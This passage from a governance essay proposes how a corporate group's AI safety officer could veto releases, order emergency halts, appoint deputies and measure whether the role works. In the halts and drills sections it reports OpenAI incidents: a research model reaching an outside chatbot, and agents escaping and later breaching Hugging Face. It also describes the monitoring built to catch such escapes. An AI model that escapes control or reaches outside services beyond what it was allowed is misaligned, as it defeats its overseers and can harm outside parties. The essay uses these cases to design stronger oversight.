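An override should need the votes of two of the three committee members, even if one is absent. If the committee misses its deadline, the veto stands. The parent's full board may still want to make the final decision. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's board could override an ethics board by the same majority, which here would mean two thirds of the directors. The chief executive should not vote, and the report to the five boards should name everyone who voted to proceed.

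### Emergency halts and the deputy

Any of the group's companies may notice that a running model is doing something dangerous, so each needs an engineer on duty who can stop it. The engineer should have to stop the model unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a similar rule that OpenAI adopted in August 2026 for likely violations of its most important security boundaries. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring behind this rule adds 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity.

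A default like this is useful because people hesitate. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September a monitor at OpenAI caught a research model reaching an outside chatbot, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, amid confusion over whether they should.

The engineer tells the officer and the other companies within an hour. Those companies then have four hours to check whether they run the same version and to halt it if they do. The halt lapses after 72 hours unless the officer confirms it. Managers can appeal a confirmed halt to the committee, which must answer within 24 hours. Nobody should lose pay or a promotion over an honest false alarm.

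If the officer doesn't respond to an emergency within an hour, or to a release file within one working day, a deputy takes over with the same powers and the same protection from dismissal. The deputy should work in Dublin if the officer works in California, so that one of them is usually awake. A second deputy needs a security clearance to cover the government-sales company. A deputy also takes any case in which the officer has already advised the other side, such as the US company's licence to the joint venture. Deputies should not lift the officer's veto without new evidence, or managers will learn to resubmit files when the officer is away.

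### A rule for the 51% joint venture

The joint venture's founding agreement should give the officer the same powers over the venture as over the group's other companies. It should also require the officer to apply the same limits to all of them, so that the partner has less reason to call safety a pretext. The partner gets the reasons for any veto and can bring its own expert to the appeal. It can also raise its own safety objection and delay the venture's release until the officer has answered in writing.

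By default, the venture should use the model through the US company's servers. If the venture needs the weights, the licence should let the officer inspect the machines that hold them and should require the venture to delete them when the licence ends.

These rights should be in the licence as well as the venture's constitution, because the parent might sell part of its stake. If it sold 2% of the venture, its stake would fall to 49% and it could lose control, while the venture kept the same model. The licence should keep the officer's powers in force however much of the venture the parent owns. It should also treat any sale that ends the parent's control as a new transfer of weights, so that the officer would have to approve the transfer again before the sale went through.

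### How to tell whether the role works

Drills are the quickest test. In December 2023 OpenAI promised regular safety drills and a board veto over release decisions, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). More recently it replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the alarm went off about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

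That is a good result, but OpenAI had improved the system after studying this incident, and a replay can't show whether a tired engineer would have stopped the run. The group should also hold unannounced drills at night and time how long each company takes to halt a harmless test model.

The committee can test the reviews by planting faults in release files, such as by swapping in results from an older version of the model. Someone has to make sure that the company can't release a model based on a doctored file. If the officer's staff find eight of ten planted faults, the best estimate of their detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Telling a good team from a mediocre one would take several years of such tests.

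Another measure is the share of decisions that managers refer to the officer on time. The total number of decisions must come from records the officer doesn't keep, such as server logs and signed contracts. Suppose the officer's register lists 40 decisions, 38 of them referred on time, which gives a share of 95%. If the logs show that the companies made 50 such decisions, the share is 76%, and the officer should look first at the ten missing from the register.

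The group should also record which advice managers rejected and why. If managers say a test was flawed, somebody can check that claim a year later, whereas "the launch was urgent" mostly shows what they cared about. For each piece of advice, including advice that managers accepted, the register should show what changed in the product as a result. The Oversight Board's 75% includes recommendations that Meta adopted only in part, and the part it left out may have been the important one.

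Overrides will be few, so each is worth reviewing individually. For each one, the committee should record what it expects to happen and return to the case six months later. If the committee has never overridden the officer, that may be because it trusts the officer's judgement or because the officer has blocked only releases that nobody wanted much.

Later incidents in releases that the officer approved are the closest thing to a measure of safety, but serious ones should be rare. Even twenty approved releases without a serious incident would be consistent with a true incident rate of up to about 14% per release. Near misses provide more data. The officer could also record, before each release, the probability of a serious incident within six months. If one in five of the releases rated at 2% leads to such an incident, the officer is too optimistic.

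A count of vetoes would be much easier to collect than these measures, but it can mislead. One officer might review 30 releases in a year and veto six, all of them minor updates that turn out to be harmless. Another might review 30 and veto none, but managers repair seven models on that officer's advice and abandon two others. The first officer would look tougher but would probably have prevented less harm. The count may also miss models that managers withdraw themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If the officer's rewards depended on the count, the officer would veto more releases or stop raising objections, depending on whether the group rewarded a high or a low count.

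Somebody outside the officer's team should check these figures. In the more ambitious versions of their proposal, Homewood and colleagues suggest a compliance review every 12 months, for example by an accounting firm and a firm that tests AI models. The group could add a review after every override. The reviewers should also ask staff in private whether they would expect trouble for halting a model, because a procedure can look fine in the register even if staff are afraid to use it.

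### What a small developer could drop

A developer with 30 employees and two companies, one that trains its model and one that sells it, doesn't need most of this design. Its officer can be part-time, as long as they don't also run the product. One independent director can do the work of the committee, and an outside engineer on call can serve as deputy. With one or two releases a year, the officer can give advice in three working days and the director can settle an appeal in two. The percentages would mean little with so few decisions, so the developer can keep a list of the decisions instead.

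Outside reviews are harder to shrink. Homewood and colleagues point out that some of the costs stay the same however narrow the review is, so a small company may be unable to afford one. The cheapest version they describe covers only documents such as policies and organization charts, happens at no fixed interval, and delays nothing. A small developer would probably get more for its money by hiring an independent tester to attack the filter for a week.

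A small group should keep the written reasons, the emergency halt, and the veto over first releases and transfers of weights, because its model can do as much damage as the same model from a large one. It should add the group register and the rules for second releases as soon as another of its companies can release the model or holds a copy of the weights, even if the group still has only 30 employees.
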